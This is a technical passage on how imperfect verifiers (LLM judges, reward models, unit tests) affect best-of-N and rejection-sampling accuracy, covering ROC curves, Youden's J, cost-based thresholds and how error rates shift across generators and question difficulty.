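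| Candidates (N) | Three-grade judge | Overconfident judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 8 | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| 16 | 86% | 83% | 86% |
| 64 | 93% | 75% | 94% |
| 256 | 93% | 41% | 98% |
| No limit | 93% | 20% | 100% |

With the overconfident judge, accuracy peaks at 85% at about 24 candidates. Beyond that, a larger batch is more likely to include one of the rare wrong answers that the judge grades "certain", and best-of-N always returns a "certain" candidate if there is one. Accuracy eventually drops to 20%, no better than choosing at random. With rejection sampling, the developer could avoid this by accepting the top two grades, which keeps accuracy at 93%.

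### Small budgets do not predict large ones

With up to eight candidates, these three judges have accuracies within one percentage point of each other. Someone who tested them only in that range could not tell that their accuracies approach 93%, 20% and 100% as the number of candidates grows.

Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen with any imperfect verifier whose limit is below 100%. For any number of candidates n and any margin of error, there are two other scores that match the verifier's best-of-N accuracy within that margin for every N up to n, but one has a limit of zero and the other has a limit of 100%. They construct these scores by changing the ROC curve only where F is below some tiny value δ. This changes the accuracy by at most N(1 − π)δ, the average number of wrong candidates per batch with scores in that range. If δ is small enough, the change has no noticeable effect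 on accuracy until N is very large.

A concave ROC curve rules out a decline in accuracy but not a large improvement. An error term that is multiplied by 0.999 with each candidate barely changes over the first dozen candidates but is close to zero after several thousand. Similarly, even if the accuracy of rejection sampling is known exactly up to some average budget, its limit could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the curve is also concave and accuracy is still rising at that budget, the limit could be anywhere from the current accuracy to 100%.

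These are worst-case results, and typical verifiers may be less misleading. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 collections of scored answers and found that the median best-of-N curve came within about three points of its best value by N = 10.

Sarkar and Baichoo also calculate how many answers are needed to guarantee an estimate of best-of-N accuracy. A rare answer can outscore everything seen so far and have the opposite label. If such an answer turns up once in about 700 draws, it can shift best-of-64 accuracy by more than six points. Any valid method must therefore generate roughly 2,000 answers to guarantee the whole accuracy curve up to 64 candidates to within about three points, whatever the verifier. This minimum grows in proportion to the largest N. The number needed in practice is usually much higher, because the correctness of the selected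 answers also varies. In their study of 100 MMLU-Pro questions, a guarantee of this kind took 79,133 answers. Developers therefore cannot safely infer accuracy at a large budget from results at a small one, though they can measure it directly.

### What AUROC and the highest J leave out

Developers often compare verifiers by AUROC or by the highest J at any threshold. The three judges in the table all have an AUROC of 0.92 and a highest J of 0.80, so developers could not tell from either number how differently the judges behave with 256 candidates.

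AUROC determines best-of-N accuracy only at N = 2. For larger batches, it gives too much weight to parts of the curve that hardly matter. J is highest at the point farthest above the diagonal, where a smooth curve has a slope of 1. This point is usually well away from the origin, where the curve's slope determines the accuracy limit. The three-grade judge, for example, has its highest J at A but reaches its accuracy limit at B.

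AUROC and J can both rank verifiers in the wrong order. If A and B are separate binary verifiers, A has the higher AUROC (0.90 compared with 0.75) and the higher J, but B gives more accurate answers once the program can draw many candidates. A developer who plans to draw many candidates should look at the bottom-left corner of the curve, although that part is the hardest to estimate because few candidates score high enough to fall there.

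The same score can also select well on one benchmark and badly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into a single score. On MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems, Weaver's highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates. Language-model judges that only accept or reject selected a right answer about 81% of the time. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, Weaver's top answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for selection with a single judge call per candidate.

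### The experiments, and what changes across many questions

Dorner and colleagues tested their formulas with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. They chose a few GSM8K questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and collected 1,000 responses to each. The verifier reasoned step by step about each response and scored it from 0 to 10. In some runs the researchers averaged five scores per response to get finer distinctions. They estimated the ROC curve from the scored responses, used it to predict the accuracy of both methods, and simulated the methods by drawing repeatedly from the same responses.

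On a question with Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, the predicted accuracy was within one percentage point of the simulated accuracy. Part of one verifier's curve was not concave, but rejection sampling still beat best-of-N. On another question, several verifiers gave almost the same best-of-N accuracy for up to three candidates, but their accuracies diverged with more. Their ROC curves were similar near the top-right corner but had different slopes at the origin.

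This agreement confirms the algebra, but it is a weak test of forecasting because the curve and the simulated accuracy came from the same 1,000 responses and could hardly have differed much. A developer would need a curve estimated from one set of responses to predict accuracy on new ones, and the experiment did not test that.

The theorems apply to one question at a time. To see whether the conclusions hold on average, the researchers ran both methods on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B as verifiers. On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of samples, but best-of-N matched it at larger budgets. On GSM8K, the two verifiers did equally well at small budgets, but their performance differed noticeably at larger ones.

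To limit compute, they stopped rejection sampling after 25 draws and counted the question as wrong if the verifier had accepted nothing. This cap puts strict thresholds at a disadvantage. With B and our generator, 6% of searches would fail because of the cap alone, and the share would be higher on harder questions.

A benchmark average can hide large differences between questions. Sarkar and Baichoo plotted best-of-N accuracy for 60 MATH500 questions answered by a Llama model. The average rose smoothly, but the curves for single questions were spread from 0% to 100%. Across their 185 collections, differences between questions typically accounted for about three quarters of the variance in whether the answer selected from 64 candidates was correct.

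An ROC curve that pools many questions mixes a verifier's ability to tell easy questions from hard ones with its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones on the same question. Only the second ability helps with selecting an answer. *UniScale* (2026), a paper on choosing models and sampling budgets together, reports a pooled AUROC of 0.81 for a verifier's scores on 105,840 samples from 210 questions.

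Suppose again that our generator is right 40% of the time on half the questions and never right on the rest. A verifier that scores every answer to an easier question 1 and every other answer 0 accepts all the correct answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones. Its pooled AUROC is also 0.81, but it gives every answer to the same question the same score, so choosing among them by score is no better than choosing at random. The verifier in *UniScale* may be much better, but we can't tell from its pooled AUROC alone. Iyengar measured this effect in a verifier of software patches that tended to give higher scores on easier issues. Its AUROC was 0.79 when pooled and 0.75 within issues.

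### Forecasting from a small sample

Iyengar tested how well the binned formula forecasts accuracy when fitted to a small sample. One software agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-Bench Verified, and a language model scored every patch. Iyengar used six attempts per issue to estimate how often the agent was right and how the scores of correct and wrong patches were distributed. Iyengar then used the formula to predict how often the highest-scoring of N patches would be correct, for N up to 16.

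A power law fitted to success rates in the six-attempt sample was more accurate than the formula, with an average error of 1.6 percentage points compared with 3.3. Without an adjustment for the higher scores on easier issues, the formula's error was 4.5 points. The formula's error came from the top of the score distribution, where six attempts per issue provide little data. When Iyengar replaced the observed distribution of high scores with a smooth bell curve, the forecast for 16 attempts went from 2.4 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

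The power law's success is consistent with the proof that extrapolation can fail, because sixteen attempts is less than three times the sample size and a smooth curve often continues smoothly over so short a range. Power laws did much worse when accuracy levelled off. In simulations with a verifier that accepts or rejects, a power law fitted to 32 samples missed by 7.6 points when forecasting up to 8,192 samples, while Iyengar's formula for that kind of verifier missed by 1.9. Nobody has run the equivalent test for top-score selection with a real agent, because Iyengar could find no public data with more than about 25 labelled attempts per issue.

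### Scores that depend on the other candidates

The theorems of Dorner and colleagues assume that a candidate's score depends only on the question and that candidate. Some newer verifiers deliberately use the other candidates too. The verifier in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate using the generator's internal representations of all the candidates' answers. If many lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, for example, that is evidence for the answer. On difficult maths benchmarks, the method improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6% over strong verifiers that score candidates separately.

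The same candidate can then get a different score in a batch of 4 than in a batch of 64, so the verifier has no single ROC curve from which to calculate accuracy at every N. A developer could measure a curve for each batch size, but the integral would still not apply, because it requires the scores within a batch to be independent.

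## The error rates needed for a target accuracy, and where to set the threshold

So far we have calculated the accuracy of accepted answers from a verifier's error rates. Developers often start instead with a target accuracy and want to know what error rates would achieve it.

### The likelihood ratio a target requires

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by T/F. To raise accuracy from π to a target a, a verifier therefore needs

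T/F ≥ [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − π) / π].

The first bracket is the odds of being right at the target accuracy, and the second is the odds that the generator is wrong. For our generator and a 95% target, they are 19 and 4, so the ratio must be at least 76. To reach that, a verifier with T = 0.9 must accept no more than 1.2% of wrong answers. Verifier A has a ratio of 9 and verifier B has a ratio of 50, so both fall short.

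The required ratio varies enormously with the generator and the target:

| Base accuracy (π) | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 396 | 891 | 1,881 | 9,801 |
| 5% | 76 | 171 | 361 | 1,881 |
| 20% | 16 | 36 | 76 | 396 |
| 50% | 4 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 80% | 1 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 25 |

Harder questions need far stricter verifiers because they produce more wrong answers for each right one. When base accuracy falls from 20% to 1%, the number of wrong answers per right answer rises from 4 to 99, so the same F lets through about 25 times as many wrong answers for each right one. With verifier A, accepted answers are 90% accurate when the generator's base accuracy is 50%, but only 8% accurate when it is 1%. A ratio calculated from a benchmark's average base accuracy will therefore be too low for the harder questions. If the generator never answers a question correctly,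 no verifier can reach the target accuracy on it.

Most of the improvement has to come from lowering F. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 only doubles T/F, while cutting F from 10% to 0.1% multiplies it by a hundred. A low T mainly increases the number of draws needed. Rejection sampling with accuracy a takes a/(πT) draws on average, which follows from the formulas of Dorner and colleagues. Reaching 95% with our generator takes 5.3 draws if T = 0.9 and 9.5 if T = 0.5, provided F is low enough in each case.

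A developer can't determine from Youden's index alone whether a verifier meets the target accuracy. A verifier with J = 0.8 might accept 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones, so every answer it accepted would be right. Another verifier with the same J might accept all the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates would be 5, and only 56% of the answers it accepted from our generator would be right.

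The lowest ratio compatible with a given J is 1/(1 − J). A J of 0.987 therefore guarantees 95% accuracy for our generator, but only about 80% for a generator that is right 5% of the time. For any J below 1, J alone can't guarantee the target accuracy if the generator's base accuracy is low enough; the developer also needs to know F. A verifier with a low J can still reach the target. One that accepts 10% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.099, yet it gets our generator to 96%, with an average of 48 draws per accepted answer.

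Published error rates are often far from meeting these requirements. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by the verifiers that supply training rewards, lists a language-model verifier with 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500. If those are shares of the wrong and the correct answers respectively, its ratio is 2.5, which would raise our generator's accuracy from 20% to only 38%. The review also lists a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its ratio is 30, which would raise accuracy to 88%. The two verifiers' values of J are much closer, at 0.50 and 0.59. However, the wrong answers in the AceMath test were synthetic corruptions, and a generator's own mistakes may be harder to catch. Confirming that F is around 1% also takes many labelled wrong answers.

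### What a wrong answer costs

A target of 95% is usually a round number that somebody chose. The cost of mistakes gives a better-founded target. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and giving no answer earns nothing. Submitting accepted answers then pays only if the odds that they are right exceed c, which means

T/F > c(1 − π) / π.

This is the earlier requirement with a target of c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses four times what a right one gains, more than 80% of accepted answers must be right, and our generator needs a verifier with a ratio above 16. Verifier A's ratio is too low. Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 180 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, for a total of 180 − 320 = −140. B accepts 100 correct and 8 wrong, which gives 100 − 32 = 68. A breaks even at c = 2.25 and B at c = 12.5.

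More attempts do not help A. On a question with fixed error rates, every accepted answer has the same expected value, which for A is negative, so more attempts only raise the chance of submitting an answer at an expected loss. The best number of attempts is then zero. When questions differ in difficulty, the best number can also be small but positive, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*.

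Some developers can also pay for a better check, such as expert review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses this choice for a cheap verifier whose scores are calibrated, meaning that each score equals the probability that the answer is right. The best policy at each score is to accept, reject or pay for the better check, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

This example uses the three-grade judge with c = 4 and an infallible expert who charges 0.4 per answer. Rejecting a correct answer gives up the 1 it would have earned.

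| Judge's grade | Expected cost of submitting | Of rejecting | Of expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surely right | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Probably right | 1.89 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Lowest | 3.89 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The developer should submit the answers with the top grade, send those with the middle grade to the expert and reject the rest. The expert then reviews only 152 of the 1,000 candidates. This works because the judge's top and bottom grades are decisive, a property that *When to Trust the Cheap Check* calls sharpness. A calibrated judge that gave every answer a 20% chance of being right would be useless for sorting them.

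### Chains of steps

Many tasks require every step in a series to be right. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole series succeeds is the per-step accuracy raised to the power of the number of steps. A 90% chance of success over 50 steps therefore requires a per-step accuracy of 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%.

Suppose the generator gets each step right 90% of the time. Without a verifier, it completes the chain 0.5% of the time. To reach the target, the odds that each step is correct must rise from 9 to about 474, so the verifier needs a likelihood ratio of about 53. Using A at each step gives a 54% chance of success and takes 61 draws on average for the whole chain. B gives an 89% chance, just below the target, and takes 111 draws.

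The required ratio grows roughly in proportion to the length of the chain, so 100 steps would need about 105. It also depends heavily on when the developer checks the work. Checking only the finished chain would mean starting from a base accuracy of 0.5%, which would require a ratio of about 1,700. The generator would also need 194 attempts on average to produce each correct chain, and more attempts if the verifier rejected some of the correct ones.

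Dropping the assumption that steps are independent makes the requirement only slightly stricter. *Odds Law* shows that, whatever the dependence between steps, the chance of failure is at most the sum of the per-step error rates. An error rate of 0.2% on each of 50 steps therefore guarantees at least 90% success, which requires a ratio of 55 instead of 53. If errors tend to cluster in the same chains, the true success rate will be higher than the calculation based on independence suggests. The assumption that a single wrong step ruins the result is more questionable, since an agent may notice an early mistake and repair it.

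### Setting the threshold for a single candidate

A developer whose verifier produces scores can choose among the points on its ROC curve. For a single candidate, the expected value of using a threshold is

πT − c(1 − π)F.

Lowering the threshold slightly lets in more correct answers and more wrong ones. This is worthwhile as long as the increase in T divided by the increase in F exceeds c(1 − π)/π. The best threshold is therefore the one at which the slope of the ROC curve equals c(1 − π)/π. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) derives this condition and shows that only one point satisfies it if the likelihood ratio always rises with the score.

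J is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. The two thresholds coincide when c = π/(1 − π), which is 0.25 for our generator. The threshold with the highest J accepts every answer that is more likely to be right than a random draw from the generator, which for our generator means any answer with more than a 20% chance of being right. Someone with c = 4 should accept only answers with more than an 80% chance of being right.

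The table shows how much this can matter for the three-grade judge. It gives the total value from 1,000 candidates when the program submits every one that passes.

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Submit everything | Accept the top two grades (A) | Accept the top grade (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 160 | 98 |
| 1 | −600 | 100 | 92 |
| 2 | −1,400 | 20 | 84 |
| 4 | −3,000 | −140 | 68 |
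| 16 | −12,600 | −1,100 | −28 |

A has the highest J and is the best choice for any c between about 0.03 and 1.1. Above 1.1, B is better, and above 12.5, submitting nothing is best. Three grades give the developer few thresholds to choose from, so the threshold with the highest J is the right one over a wider range of c than the exact condition implies.

The row for c = 2 shows why passing the break-even test is not enough. A's ratio of 9 exceeds the required 8, so A yields a small net gain. But A also accepts the 152 "probably right" answers that B rejects, and submitting those 80 correct and 72 wrong answers loses 64. T/F describes all the accepted answers as a group, but moving the threshold affects only the answers at the margin, which the slope describes.

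### The case against maximising J

Medical statisticians have argued for years about using J to choose thresholds, and most of their objections also apply to verifiers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call this use of J inconsistent with decision theory. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a malignant tumour. Clinicians in different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. In the study's data 49% of the tumours were malignant, so maximising J would imply a threshold of about 49%, higher than any the clinicians proposed.

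The resulting losses can be large. In a study of hepatitis C, Colli, Fraquelli and colleagues (2016), in *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, asked ten Italian liver centres to compare the benefit of treating a patient who has significant liver scarring with the harm of treating one who does not. For the newest drugs, the average answer was that the benefit is 8.3 times as large. The researchers then used the slope condition to choose a cut-off for a scan that measures the stiffness of the liver:

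| Cut-off for 1,000 patients | Ill patients missed | Patients treated unnecessarily | Total harm, counting a missed patient as 8.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest J (9.3 kPa) | 138 | 81 | 1,226 |
| In use at the time (7.65 kPa) | 73 | 167 | 773 |
| Slope condition (4.5 kPa) | 6 | 413 | 463 |

The weight of 8.3 is a rough judgement, and the centres' answers ranged from 4 to 17. But the cut-off from the slope condition does the least harm even with a weight of 4. A lenient threshold is better here because missing a patient is worse than treating someone needlessly. A strict threshold will often be better for a verifier whose accepted answers go straight to users.

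The threshold with the highest J can even be worse than having no test. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, fitted a model of death from coronary heart disease to data on 4,658 people, 30% of whom had died of it within 30 years. J was highest at a predicted risk of 0.306. For decision-makers whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using the J cut-off was worse than treating nobody or treating everybody. Verifier A at c = 4 is also worse than submitting nothing, which would avoid a loss of 140.

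Smits adds that the threshold that maximises J stays the same when prevalence changes, but the best threshold for fixed error penalties does not. For a verifier, prevalence corresponds to base accuracy. Suppose accepting a right answer gains one point and accepting a wrong one loses one point. With our generator, the three-grade judge does slightly better at A than at B. If the generator is right only 10% of the time, the judge breaks even at A but gains 41 points per 1,000 candidates at B. J is highest at A in both cases, so a developer who uses it to set the threshold will be too lenient on the harder questions.

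Some researchers defend equal weighting for particular uses. Smits points out that J suits screening for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends the patient to a doctor and a missed case is the more serious error. A verifier that selects answers for expert review is in a similar position when right answers are rare. Collot and colleagues recommend the J-maximising threshold for judges that compare models' pass rates, where nobody acts on the individual answers. An exact value of c is seldom necessary. Smits notes that it is enough to know roughly which error matters more, and that a test still in development doesn't need a threshold.

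### The best threshold depends on the number of attempts

The slope condition applies to a single candidate. With more attempts, rejecting a correct answer does less harm because the program can draw another candidate, so the best threshold becomes stricter.

We saw earlier that a program does best by accepting everything if it can make only one draw, using threshold A if it can make 2 to 11, and using threshold B if it can make 12 or more. That assumed a wrong answer is no worse than no answer (c = 0). If a wrong answer is worse, B becomes the better choice sooner, from 9 draws if c = 0.25 and from 7 if c = 0.5. If c = 1, the two thresholds are practically tied at two draws and B is clearly ahead from three. The threshold with the highest J is therefore a good choice for this judge only when the program can make few draws and a wrong answer is not much worse than no answer.

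Iyengar found the same pattern with software agents on SWE-Bench Verified, comparing no filter with minimum verifier scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With one attempt per issue, filtering at 0.5 cut the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The benchmark treats a wrong patch as no worse than a missing one, so filtering a single attempt could only lower the score. The same filter might be worthwhile for a team that has to clean up after wrong patches. If it removed a third of them, it would break even when a wrong patch did a third as much harm as a right patch did good.

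Iyengar also built a planner that chooses a threshold for each number of attempts. It estimates the base accuracy and error rates from labelled attempts on half of the issues, then calculates the expected resolve rate at each threshold. It chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Iyengar tested these choices on the other half of the issues and measured their *regret*, which is how many percentage points lower the resolve rate was than with the best threshold in hindsight. The regret figures are averages over one to 16 attempts and ten random splits.

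| How the threshold is chosen | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Planner, with true- and false-positive rates that both vary between issues | 0.33 |
| Planner that picks between the two error-rate models automatically | 0.56 |
| Planner, with the same true-positive rate on every issue | 2.36 |
| Always 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No filter | 3.58 |

Planning with a single true-positive rate was hardly better than always using a threshold of 0.5. At 16 attempts, the planner using that single rate wrongly chose the strictest threshold. The verifier accepted patches more readily on easy issues, so a strict threshold probably left too many hard issues with no accepted patch. A single true-positive rate would not show this.

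Submitting the highest-scoring patch beat every threshold with two or more attempts, but it always submits something, which is a drawback when mistakes are heavily penalized. Suppose the three-grade judge scores eight candidates from our generator and c = 4. Always submitting the highest-scoring answer gives an average score of −0.40 per question, while submitting it only if the judge grades it "surely right" gives 0.38.

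## Why one verifier has different error rates on different generators and tasks

T and F are averages over the right and wrong answers that one generator gives to one set of questions, although the calculations so far have treated them as fixed properties of the verifier. If a developer switches to a new generator or to harder questions, both rates can change even if the verifier doesn't.

### What the rates average over

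Suppose the unit tests for a median function use only lists of odd length. If half of one generator's wrong programs fail only on lists of even length and the other half fail on every list, the tests accept half of the wrong programs, so F is 50%. If only 5% of another generator's wrong programs fail only on lists of even length and the rest fail on every list, F is 5%.

The false positive rate F is a sum over the kinds of mistake a generator makes. Each kind contributes its share of the generator's wrong answers, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts it. The verifier determines only the chance of acceptance. The true positive rate T works the same way for correct answers. For example, a checker that rejects "1/2" because the reference is "0.5" has a lower T on a generator that usually writes fractions than on one that usually writes decimals.

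Stroebl and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. One problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early coding model, wrote a program that also converted each number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

F can also depend on the pairing of generator and verifier. In an experiment reported in *Verification Mirage* (2026), models graded wrong answers to medical questions about images. The answers came from six generators, and the verifiers weren't told which model had written each one. Some verifiers accept more wrong answers from all generators, and some generators make more convincing mistakes. After the researchers adjusted for both, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still consistently higher when the verifier had written it.

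A verifier may therefore catch nearly all random errors and still miss the ones that the generator it checks tends to make. For this reason, *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring false acceptances on that generator's mistakes, rather than on synthetic mistakes or another model's.

### Weak models and weak tests

In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues studied whether a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its program passed the tests. Their verifiers were the original unit tests of HumanEval and of MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. They determined which programs were really correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same problems. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They removed problems on which a program passed the extended tests but failed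 the original ones, so T was 100% and false positives were the only errors left.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Resampling cannot raise a model's accuracy above the verifier's precision on that model's outputs. For many of the weaker models, this precision was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. Precision was below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems.

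The researchers then penalized wrong answers. They took 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each of four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, shuffled them 1,000 times and each time returned the first program that passed the verifier. A correct program scored 1 and no answer scored 0. When a wrong program scored −4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With smaller penalties, the best limit was much higher for some model families, such as Code Llama, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

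A simple model from the same paper shows why the best limit is so low. It divides the HumanEval problems into two groups. Llama 3.1 8B solves the easier 58% of problems 87% of the time and the harder 42% only 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. From these figures we can calculate how likely each attempt is to end the search with a correct or a wrong program:

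| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | Correct per wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

Another attempt is worthwhile only if the ratio in the last column exceeds the penalty for a wrong program. If the penalty is 1, it is best to stop after two attempts; if it is 2, after one; and if it is 10, it is best not to try at all. The ratio falls because the problems left for later attempts are mainly the harder ones.

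### Why stronger models' mistakes pass more often

Iyengar used the same programs to measure F itself and found that it is higher for stronger models. The original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. The rank correlation between F and single-attempt accuracy was 0.97 across 17 models, and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier study by Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong, and found that it is higher for weaker models.

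Both can be true. Suppose a weak generator writes correct programs 10% of the time and a strong one 85% of the time. Each writes 2,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one. The values of F below are Iyengar's for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o.

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 200 | 1,700 |
| Wrong programs | 1,800 | 300 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 27 | 93 |
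| Share of wrong programs accepted (F) | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 5% |
| Youden's index | 0.985 | 0.69 |

The strong generator has a much lower J, but its accepted programs are still more accurate than the weak one's, because its odds of being right are 51 times as high and its F is only 21 times as high. The tests would have to accept more than about 77% of the strong generator's wrong programs before the weak generator's accepted programs were more accurate.

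Language-model judges show a similar rise in F. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models answer more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then mark one another's answers without reference answers. On the maths questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct answer from Qwen3-32B, its J on that generator would be only 0.17.

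The researchers calculated F only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, so the rise cannot come only from strong generators making mistakes on different questions. They attribute it to how the mistakes look. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a coherent solution with a wrong answer.

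*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same pattern for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were near the frontier at the time. Each model checked individual steps in the three models' solutions to very hard maths problems. All three were better at spotting errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, than errors by the other two. T also varied. Gemini accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's.

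Errors in the extended tests may exaggerate the trend for code. A correct program that passes the original tests but wrongly fails the extended ones counts as a false positive. Strong generators write more correct programs and fewer wrong ones, so these errors inflate their F far more. Suppose the extended tests in our example wrongly failed 2% of correct programs. About 35 of the strong generator's 93 accepted "wrong" programs would then be correct, compared with 4 of the weak generator's 27.

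The benchmarks do contain label errors. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP problems on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, mainly because the extended checker crashed on large numbers. Iyengar's analysis may also include faulty problems, because it lists 399 MBPP problems, the number in MBPP+ before its makers removed 21 broken ones. The judges' results in mathematics and other subjects do not rely on these tests, so label errors are unlikely to explain the whole trend.

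### What this does to the gain from verification

A higher F reduces what a strong generator gains from having its answers checked. The gain is also limited because a strong generator gives few wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter answers from Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B to 181 fairly easy maths problems. Filtering cut the larger model's lead in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. This reduction was unusually large, as filtering in most cases narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger models by 30–50% across the full datasets.

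A better verifier may help a strong generator only a little. In a comparison of GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, the difference in accuracy gain shrank as the generators became stronger. Neither verifier raised the strongest generators' accuracy by more than about 10 points.

### Resetting the threshold for each generator

If a verifier produces scores, a developer may be able to undo the rise in F by changing the threshold. Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models that had scored MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the bigger generator than from the smaller one. Iyengar then gave each generator its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. Only 9 of the 19 then accepted a larger share of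 the bigger generator's wrong answers, about what we would expect by chance.

Iyengar concludes that the reward models generally give the stronger generator's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. A fixed threshold is then a different point on the ROC curve for each generator. Suppose the three-grade judge's threshold gives it the error rates of B on a weak generator. On a stronger one, higher scores might push more answers over the threshold and give the judge the rates of A. F would rise from 1% to 10% and J from 0.49 to 0.80, although the judge would be just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as before. Raising the threshold for the stronger generator would restore B's rates.

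Test suites offer no such adjustment, because developers normally require a program to pass every test, which is already the strictest setting. They could accept programs that pass fewer tests, but that would only let in more wrong programs. To reduce F, they have to write better tests.

The evidence for resetting thresholds comes from two models of one family on one benchmark. Counting how many reward models favour each generator also does not measure the size of the remaining differences. But the same general leniency could explain part of what Zhou and colleagues found, because their judges also accepted more of the stronger generators' correct answers. Those judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so they had no threshold to reset.

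### Differences between questions

A verifier's error rates also vary from question to question, even with a single generator. Zhou and colleagues ranked questions by how often the 15 models solved them. Judges accepted more of the correct answers on easier questions, but F showed no consistent trend. According to *Checking the Checkers*, judges in that study rejected 0.6% of correct answers in the easiest quarter of questions and 49% in the hardest.

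Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the wrong answer may reject a correct one. In one study, 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems involved a mistake of this kind.

Iyengar found that F varies with difficulty too. On the GPQA science questions, T and F for a pool of eight judges had rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.65 with a measure of difficulty, which appears to be the share of attempts that succeed. If so, the judges were more lenient on easier questions. As we saw, Iyengar's verifier of software patches also gave higher scores on easier issues, which inflated its pooled AUROC. An issue's average score had a correlation of 0.59 with how often the agent resolved it.

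Pooled rates are misleading because right and wrong answers come from different mixtures of questions. Most correct answers come from easier questions and most wrong answers from harder ones, so the pooled T mainly reflects the easier questions and the pooled F the harder ones. A judge that is lenient on easy questions and strict on hard ones will therefore have a high pooled T and a low pooled F, and its pooled J can be higher than its J on any single question.

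A positive pooled J can also hide a question on which the verifier does harm. Suppose our generator answers two questions 500 times each and is right 36% of the time on one and 4% on the other:

| | Easier question | Harder question | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted | 179 of 180 | 1 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| Wrong candidates accepted | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 | 80 of 800 |
| True-positive rate | 99% | 5% | 90% |
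| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Youden's index | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 85% | 2% | 69% |

The pooled rates equal those of verifier A, but on the harder question the verifier rejects 19 of the 20 correct answers and accepts 48 wrong ones. Filtering therefore lowers accuracy on that question from 4% to 2%. A judge might make these errors if it had reached the same wrong answer as some of the candidates.

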